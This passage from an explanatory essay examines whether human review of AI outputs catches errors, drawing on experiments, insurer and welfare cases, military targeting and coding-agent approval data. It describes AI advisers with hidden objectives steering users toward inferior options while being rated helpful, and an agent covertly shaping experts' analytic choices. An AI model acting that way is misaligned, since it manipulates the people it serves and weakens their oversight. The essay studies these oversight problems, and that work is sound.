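| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they treated far more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65 percent of that group would have recovered, against 48 percent of the other. Anyone comparing these overall recovery rates would have thought the labels were right. To find the error, doctors had to compare treated patients across the two groups. In the second experiment, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A benefits agency that mostly investigates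 the people its software flags will collect the same kind of misleading evidence.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, so being a doctor seems to have made little difference. But the task left out much of the information doctors know how to use, such as a patient's history and the course of the disease. Participants also weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI, and many may have assumed that someone had. Doctors normally have good reason to follow a tested classification even when a few dozen patients seem to contradict it. The high ratings for a useless drug are harder to excuse, because participants were warned that nobody had yet proved it effective.

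### Advice that comes with reasons

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written rationale, which gives reviewers something to check, improves their review of AI recommendations. In their Harvard Business School working paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's written reasons.

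Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to side with its recommendation than those without it. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection, which is worrying because screeners rarely find out what a rejected proposal would have become. Both groups with AI screened better than the group without, as measured against detailed expert assessments. But the written reasons led evaluators to follow the AI more often without improving their decisions. Evaluators screening many proposals quickly may have treated a fluent explanation as a sign of quality instead of testing its claims.

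Having an AI's answer available can keep people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but almost nobody with access to AI did. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. Because the AI was wrong by design, these figures don't measure the harm done by an AI that is usually right. They are still relevant to review forms that offer only "approve" and "reject", because those forms have no option for "I don't know".

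Asking users whether an AI's advice was useful won't reveal that it steered them wrong. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about financial or emotional decisions. Two versions of the AI had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by about five to eight, yet between 76 and 87 percent of participants called them helpful.

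### A coin flip behind the advice

The tasks in all of these experiments had right and wrong answers, or at least better and worse ones, but much expert work consists of choices on which specialists could reasonably disagree. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

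They recruited 50 analysts who specialize in causal inference, the estimation of causes and effects from data. The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to study a fictional farming cooperative. Its board wanted to know whether to extend an advisory service to all its farms or to end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. To estimate the gain, an analyst had to make four choices:

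- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare changes over time, or compare farms directly with a statistical adjustment;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- weight every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

Each choice had two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points. A separate coin flip for each analyst and choice determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent argued honestly for the assigned option, and its instructions allowed it to switch if the data clearly supported the other one.

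The analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. Half of their choices would have matched the coin by chance, so the trial's main estimate of the agent's influence is 72 percentage points. For example, suppose the coin determined 72 percent of the choices and analysts would have made the other 28 percent the same way regardless. Half of those 28 percent would match the coin by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

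KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77 percent of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. When they did have one, they switched 60 percent of the time if the agent disagreed and about 7 percent of the time if it agreed. In 39 percent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference.

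A fifth coin flip set the agent's view on the final recommendation. This view shifted recommendations by 17 percentage points, a much weaker effect than the agent had on the earlier choices and not a statistically significant one (p = 0.069). But the agent may still have influenced the recommendation through those earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the earlier coin flips alone, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. If one set of choices puts the gain at 5 percent and another puts it at 2, applying the board's threshold can lead to opposite recommendations.

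### What the analysts said afterwards

When the analysts later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The 15 percent figure is weak evidence that the agent planted ideas in people's minds unnoticed, though some commentators took it as proof. People justifying a statistical method normally give the reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it, and an analyst persuaded by a good argument from the agent would repeat that argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or just went along. The Transmitter describes a more direct test, in which real estate agents valued houses after researchers had manipulated the listing prices. The prices influenced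 the real estate agents as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the real estate agents mostly denied it.

The result matters to institutions whichever explanation is right, because written justifications are among the main records that regulators ask reviewers to keep. These justifications gave little sign of how much the agent had contributed.

The trial probably overstates the influence of an ordinary agent, because this one had instructions to take a side. It also used a single task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits the scope for choosing a favourable method later, but they did so only after 17 participants had started.

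### Fewer flaws, more agreement

The agent made the analysts less independent, but it also seems to have improved their work considerably. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because 新智元 reports that the people without AI had chosen to work that way. There were only 11 of them, so the percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups may already have differed in skill or care.

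In a smaller experiment, 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with the same agent (Ma et al., 2026, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*). Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

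### Deference when neither option is wrong

Researchers usually define overreliance as accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance as rejecting advice that is right. Neither definition applies to a choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost, but the coin flips can still reveal deference. They have no connection with the farms, so if the analysts' choices change with the coin, something other than the merits of the two options must be influencing them. This method can detect deference only across a group, because any one analyst might have preferred the agent's option anyway.

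Deference can do harm even when both options are defensible. The cooperative's board had asked for an expert judgment about which measure suited its purposes, and it could have received opposite recommendations depending on the coins. Deferring on one minor choice may do no harm, and it saves the analyst time. But Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound while resting on judgment calls that its author barely considered. A reviewer who checks the code and arithmetic of such an analysis will find nothing to correct. Before signing an analysis, Turner expects to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under others.

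### Several approvals from one model

In the trial, separate coin flips gave different analysts different advice. An AI's own preferences vary much less. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, according to KIberblick. At that rate, two runs would match on all five choices at least 83 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent (1 in 32) for two people choosing at random between two options each time.

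Suppose three analysts study the same question with separate copies of one agent, and all the copies favour yield per hectare. If each analyst follows the agent 86 percent of the time, all three will choose yield per hectare in 0.86³, or 64 percent, of cases. Three people tossing coins would all get the same result only 25 percent of the time. A manager who receives three matching reports may think the analysts have confirmed each other's work, when most of the agreement comes from the agent. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could create a false consensus and even make safety reviews of AI less independent.

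The same problem affects outputs that are plainly wrong. If three reviewers each miss 30 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 2.7 percent of errors get past all three. If all three instead ask the same model whether the output is right and accept its answer, and the model misses 30 percent of errors, then 30 percent get past all three, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed. Even reviewers who use no AI can miss the same errors if they all work from the same AI-written summary. An extra approval is most useful when the reviewer has consulted a source that neither the model nor the other reviewers supplied.

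### From the laboratory to daily work

The scores in these experiments don't carry over directly to a hospital or a benefits office. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI was wrong about anything from one recording in ten to all of them. Few institutions would knowingly keep a system that was wrong so often, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Reviewers at work also get tired and have other duties. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and she has more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment. Some of these differences make errors harder to catch and others make them easier, and nobody knows their combined effect.

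The experiments do establish that review removes some errors. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten heart sounds, so the participants' 58 percent accuracy there was also their catch rate. Without them, every one of those errors would have stood. But their first-block accuracy of 81 percent, with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, means that they also spoiled correct answers. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers put right and *s* the share of correct outputs that they spoil, review improves on the AI alone only if

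*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

If the participants had caught 58 percent of the errors in the first block too, they must have changed about 16 percent of the correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 22 percent of the time. If reviewers caught the same share of errors but made only 1 percent of the correct answers wrong, review would improve accuracy whenever the AI was wrong more than 1.7 percent of the time.

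Reviewers probably change fewer correct answers to wrong ones when they can look the answer up. A doctor deciding whether a faint murmur is abnormal can only compare the AI's judgment with her own, and hers may be the wrong one. A referee who finds that a cited section of a statute doesn't exist is seldom mistaken. The experiments therefore give institutions more reason to doubt reviewers who offer a second opinion on a hard judgment than reviewers who check an output against a reliable source.

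## What approval records show in working institutions

Few workplaces run experiments on their reviewers, but many keep records of what reviewers approved, how long they took and which decisions were later reversed. Most of the records described here became public through leaks, lawsuits or audits after something had gone wrong. They can't show how often review is only a formality, because offices where review works, or where its failures go unnoticed, rarely attract public attention.

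### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and set penalties. The system decided many cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The state later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and its Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

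| Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Investigators had handled nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew, so their involvement did not guarantee a sound decision. It is much harder to tell how many errors they caught, because the state rechecked only the accusations that led to a penalty, and its figures leave out any that investigators dismissed. Suppose 85 of every 100 computer accusations were wrong, whether or not an investigator handled them, and investigators kept all 15 correct ones. To end up with 44 percent wrong, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong accusations, or 86 percent. But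 if the agency had sent them stronger cases to begin with, they might have caught none.

By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked about half of the cases with staff involvement. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals up to then to one method of calculating wages, which averaged a person's earnings over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, and so to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. An attentive investigator who used it would have made the same mistake as the computer.

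A reversal doesn't prove that the person was innocent. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. The agency also said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The distinction mattered to them because Michigan's penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and the state later agreed to a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

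### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014, clerks at Polish job centres interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers in a computer, which assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what kinds of help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the interview sounded open-ended but allowed only fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. About a third of people received profile III, which gave access to the least help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that these people had no right to appeal.

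The tool was officially advisory, because clerks could change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in 0.58 percent of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, later explained that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed that the computer was objective. The low rate could also reflect accurate profiles.

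Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out what data to collect in a regulation instead of a statute. The government abandoned profiling the following year. The ruling didn't settle whether the clerks had reviewed anything.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used a system called PXDX that checked claims against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for a given test or treatment, and flagged those that didn't match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in early 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

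One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. This would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim. Nobody can open a patient's file and weigh its contents in 1.2 seconds, so this is unusually strong evidence that the doctors reviewed nothing before signing. It doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a denial based on a simple list can be correct even if no doctor reviews it.

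At least one of Cigna's 300,000 PXDX denials was wrong. The company refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after he had taken it. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 unchallenged.

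Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the system did not prevent anyone from getting care because it reviewed claims after treatment. The company also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. A former executive who helped design the system told ProPublica that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed PXDX claims.

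Before PXDX, Cigna paid many small claims without question because a proper review cost more than the claim. Requiring a doctor's review therefore protected patients even when no doctor looked at their files. Once a doctor could sign a denial in about a second, denying small claims became profitable. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million.

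### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Former patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in November 2023 over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing home stays. UnitedHealth disputes that the software decided anything. The court let their claims for breach of contract proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

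A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase followed the introduction of nH Predict, but the insurer might have changed other policies in the same period. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected 20-day stay, that would allow a difference of almost five hours. If the report is accurate, an employee who said a patient needed another week would have missed the goal.

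The company replied that the tool is a guide for families and caregivers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, as quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that a claim that the tool has a 90 percent error rate spread online again in September 2026. The claim comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 denials is unknown and could be much lower or just as high.

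Better evidence may come from documents UnitedHealth has to hand over. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to produce records of how it developed and oversaw nH Predict, and how it evaluated and paid the employees who recommended care, but not the source code. That limit is sensible, because the pay and evaluation records could show whether employees were free to disagree, and the code could not. The court has not decided whether the software made the decisions. In May it was still changing deadlines for the stage that will determine whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of other patients.

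### What Medicare and the states now require

Since January 2024, private insurers that provide Medicare coverage have had to consider the individual patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. Under Medicare's guidance, insurers can use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they can't end coverage based on that prediction alone.

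Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not an AI tool, make any denial based on medical necessity. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, more directly addresses what happened at Cigna. It requires the insurer's medical director to personally review such denials, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Neither state sets a minimum review time, and state insurance laws generally don't cover health plans that employers fund themselves. Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing 50 denials in ten seconds, so the new wording will achieve little unless regulators ask for records like the ones ProPublica obtained.

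### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

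The army assumed that militants were men, so checking a target's sex catches only the error of marking a woman as a militant. The check would not protect a male relative of a militant, or a man with the same name. If the officers' account is accurate, the authorizing officer could do this check perfectly and still approve nearly all of the mistakes.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. The 20-second figure for Lavender comes from an anonymous officer's testimony, unlike Cigna's 1.2 seconds, which came from internal documents. The army has not published records showing how long its officers usually spent on each target.

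### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Ukrainian news report *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) gives a toll of at least 123 children. It also summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, which found that the Pentagon had relied on outdated data and satellite images and on Maven, a military AI system that helps select targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths in all and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

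Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Retired US general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

He may well be right, but a human decision would not explain much. If the officer saw the same outdated pictures as the software, the officer's approval added no independent check. The important facts are what the officer saw, how long the decision took, and whether anyone had objected. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike as part of an inquiry that began in March. The Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26, according to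 Newsweek.

US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The extra AI could help if it checks targets against newer images than the first system used.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Companies that make coding agents can count approvals in ordinary use. Claude Code traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently do refuse some things. A plan is also much more likely to differ from what the user wanted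 than a command that lists the files in a folder, so this difference doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly.

In a test with seeded errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

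This is good evidence that people stop reading repeated requests, but the exact catch rate may not apply to programmers at their own jobs. The testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with auto mode. It was more cautious in an earlier post, where it reported that auto mode let through 17 percent of 52 risky actions from real sessions and said that switching would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

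*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do damage that doesn't appear in the code, such as exposing a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may differ among developers in general.

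In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

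That interpretation is plausible, though the comparison may partly reflect who keeps using the product. In about a third of cases, users interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and in another 17 percent they did so because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These interruptions show that people were paying attention to the work, but not how many harmful actions they stopped. An interruption may also come too late, such as after the agent has deleted a database.

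### Child welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that reviewers can resist wrong outputs in daily work. Its screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of events such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, a screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

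A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. When the tool requested information from the county's databases, such as a person's history with child welfare services, it sometimes received a zero instead of the real value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores with the correct information and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that left the screeners no choice.

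The screeners used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They chose about 45 percent of cases for investigation, as they had before it arrived, but their choices now matched its risk estimates more closely. When the score on the screen called for an investigation, they chose to investigate 66 percent of the time. When the score called for one only because of the fault, they chose to investigate 57 percent of the time, overriding 43 percent of these false warnings.

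Screeners did even better when the fault made a case look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. Families with understated scores were also more likely to need help. After an investigation, the county offered services to more than half of them, compared with 15 percent of other families with the same displayed scores. Cases that should have triggered the supervisor rule were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

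De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information was a major reason. The screeners heard the caller and could look at the county's records directly, including details that the tool had wrongly counted as zero. They had also done the job before the tool existed. If the caller described a child in danger, a screener could send an investigator even if she didn't realize that the score was wrong. This would explain how screeners corrected many individual cases, apparently without discovering the fault that caused the wrong scores.

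The study has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and De-Arteaga and colleagues measured errors against the tool's own corrected estimate, which could also be wrong about a family. Screeners were less successful with overstated scores, except at the top of the scale. Still, the screeners were trained and were making real decisions about children, which no laboratory study can reproduce.

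### Time, information and the cost of disagreeing

| Setting | Time for each decision | Information besides the output | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan investigators | Unknown | Often only quarterly wages | Unknown |
| Polish clerks | Too little, by some accounts | An interview, which also supplied the tool's data | Possible trouble with supervisors |
| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds on average | A patient file they didn't open | Slower results on a monthly scorecard |
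| UnitedHealth staff | Unknown | Medical records; their use is in dispute | Missing a reported 1% target |
| Lavender officers | 20 seconds, by one account; the army disputes the account | Disputed | Unknown |
| Minab strike | Unpublished | Reportedly outdated images | Unpublished |
| Claude Code users | As long as they choose | The command and the project's files | A delay to their own work |
| Allegheny screeners | Enough to consult records | The call and the county's data | A supervisor's approval for top scores |

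Very short review times are the clearest warning sign, but a long review isn't necessarily useful. Claude Code users can study a command for as long as they like, yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous one. A Michigan investigator could have spent an hour on a quarterly wage figure without learning which weeks the person had worked.

The most useful comparison is between the Polish clerks and the Allegheny screeners. Both groups heard about a person's life directly, and both might have to involve a supervisor if they disagreed with the computer. Yet the clerks changed fewer than 1 percent of the profiles, while the screeners went against about a third of the highest-risk warnings. The difficulty of disagreeing can't explain this gap on its own. One likely reason is that the clerks' interview consisted mostly of the tool's own questions, whereas the screeners heard a caller's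 story that the tool never used. The screeners had also made these decisions before the tool was introduced, but the Polish profiles existed only because of the software.

These explanations are tentative because the two offices differed in many other ways and nobody knows how many of the Polish profiles were wrong. Allegheny's good results also might not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the office introduced the tool, who have never screened calls without a score, would override its mistakes as often.

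## Testing whether review is real

Researchers could study how Allegheny's screeners handled wrong scores because a software fault had produced some and the correct scores could be recalculated later. Other institutions can't count on a similar fault, so they have to test their reviewers. The simplest tests use numbers an office already has, while the most laborious require someone to plant mistakes in live work.

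### Why approvals look alike

The recruiter with 150 applications assessed some candidates and rejected others without reading their applications. The British privacy regulator, the ICO, reports the same pattern among real employers in *Meaningful human involvement*. The system records a manager's name, a time and a result for both kinds of decision, because it creates the entry when someone clicks, whether or not that person has read anything.

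A reviewer may have approved a different version of the document from the one the institution used. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had found invented legal authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version. The court received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins therefore wants each approval tied to a specific version. Software can do this by storing a code computed from the approved text and blocking the release of any file whose code doesn't match, since changing even one character changes the code.

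### Time

A reviewer who approves 400 files in a seven-hour day without breaks has an average of 63 seconds for each. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 250 words. If each file contains 6,000 words, reading one takes 25 minutes and reading all 400 takes 167 hours. Even someone who skims four times as fast would need six seven-hour days.

This test can prove that a reviewer did not read the files, but not that she did, because a file may stay open on her screen while she is at lunch. The average can also mislead. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each of 380 files has almost 18 minutes left for each of the other 20. Dividing her time this way may be sensible if the 380 are routine, so the office should look at review times for each kind of file. It can set a realistic minimum by timing a few careful reviews done without a deadline. Once reviewers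 know the minimum, some may wait before clicking, so it also helps to log which documents they opened.

People can work faster without doing worse work. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, followed airport screeners for four months as they examined images for up to an hour at a time. The screeners got faster during a session, but they found a smaller share of threats only when they had many images to examine per minute.

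Time records can also show that a queue was too long for anyone to have reviewed properly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, that people at Anthropic read about 50 records of its AI agents' work per week. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings, clearing them at that pace would take almost two years. Staff could work faster in an emergency, but if the same people cleared all 5,000 in a week, each warning would get a hundredth of the usual time.

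### Override rates

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs and 2 percent of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewers change 0.3 percent, or 30. Even if every change corrects a real error, they catch only 30 of 200, or 15 percent. In general,

catch rate ≤ override rate / error rate,

and the catch rate is lower if some of the changes were to sound outputs.

The calculation requires knowing the error rate. If reviewers override 0.3 percent of outputs, they could be catching every error when only 0.3 percent of outputs are wrong, but at most 6 percent of errors when 5 percent are wrong. A low override rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself show that review is failing. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British regulator's test for routine agreement also looks beyond the override rate, and the regulator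 wanted it applied through regular monitoring reports.

A worried manager might order the reviewers to change 2 percent of outputs, to match the error rate. They would need to make another 170 changes. If they picked those at random from the outputs they had approved, they would catch about three real errors and alter 167 sound outputs. The override rate would then match the error rate, but the catch rate would rise only from 15 to about 16.5 percent. Reviewers who tried to choose well would do better, but as Buser explains, people who become readier to object raise more false alarms as well as more correct objections. Reading the reasons for a sample of overrides is more useful. Reviewers should log these reasons, according to the ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organizations that use AI.

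### Defects found later

An institution can also check what happened to outputs after its reviewers approved them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies randomly sample AI-produced work and record whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, and how long it took to find them.

Comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed work takes little work once the records exist, but the results are hard to interpret. If a company reviews only its riskiest code, and that code later has as many defects as the rest, the review may have removed many defects. The records also omit any defects that nobody has noticed yet.

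### Blind second review

In a blind second review, someone judges a sample of cases from the original evidence without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's verdict. The Houston Forensic Science Center does this with some comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. Normally its second examiner can see the first one's notes and conclusions, but in a blind verification the laboratory hides both (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A manager records the two results before the examiners discuss any difference, so neither can quietly change an answer to match the other.

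In the earlier example, reviewers approved 9,970 outputs unchanged. Suppose a second person judges a random 500 of these, an expert settles every disagreement, and eight turn out to be wrong. That is 1.6 percent, which suggests that reviewers missed about 160 errors across the 9,970. Since they caught 30, their catch rate would be about 16 percent. With only eight errors in the sample, this estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the number missed runs from about 80 to 310, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 27 percent, which would suggest a weak review even at the high end.

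The errors in this sample are ones the AI really made, including kinds that nobody had thought to plant. But repeating 500 reviews at half an hour each takes 250 hours. The second reviewer can also miss errors that the first one missed, which makes the first look better than they were. On questions where specialists often disagree, the two reviewers may differ without either being wrong.

### Seeded errors

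If an office plants 60 known errors in its queue and reviewers catch 45, the catch rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 63 to 84 percent. Unlike the override calculation, this estimate doesn't depend on the AI's error rate.

The result applies only to the kinds of error planted in the test. Suppose 40 of the 60 were nonexistent court cases and 20 were real cases cited for something they don't support. Suppose also that reviewers caught all 40 of the first kind and five of the second. If four out of five of the AI's actual errors are of the second kind, the catch rate in ordinary work will be closer to 40 percent than to 75. Catch rates can also vary widely between kinds of error in practice. Blattman quotes a trial in which 607 peer reviewers for the medical journal BMJ received papers with nine major errors inserted. On average they found about three. More than 60 percent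 noticed a flaw in how patients had been assigned to treatments, so most reviewers must have missed many of the other errors.

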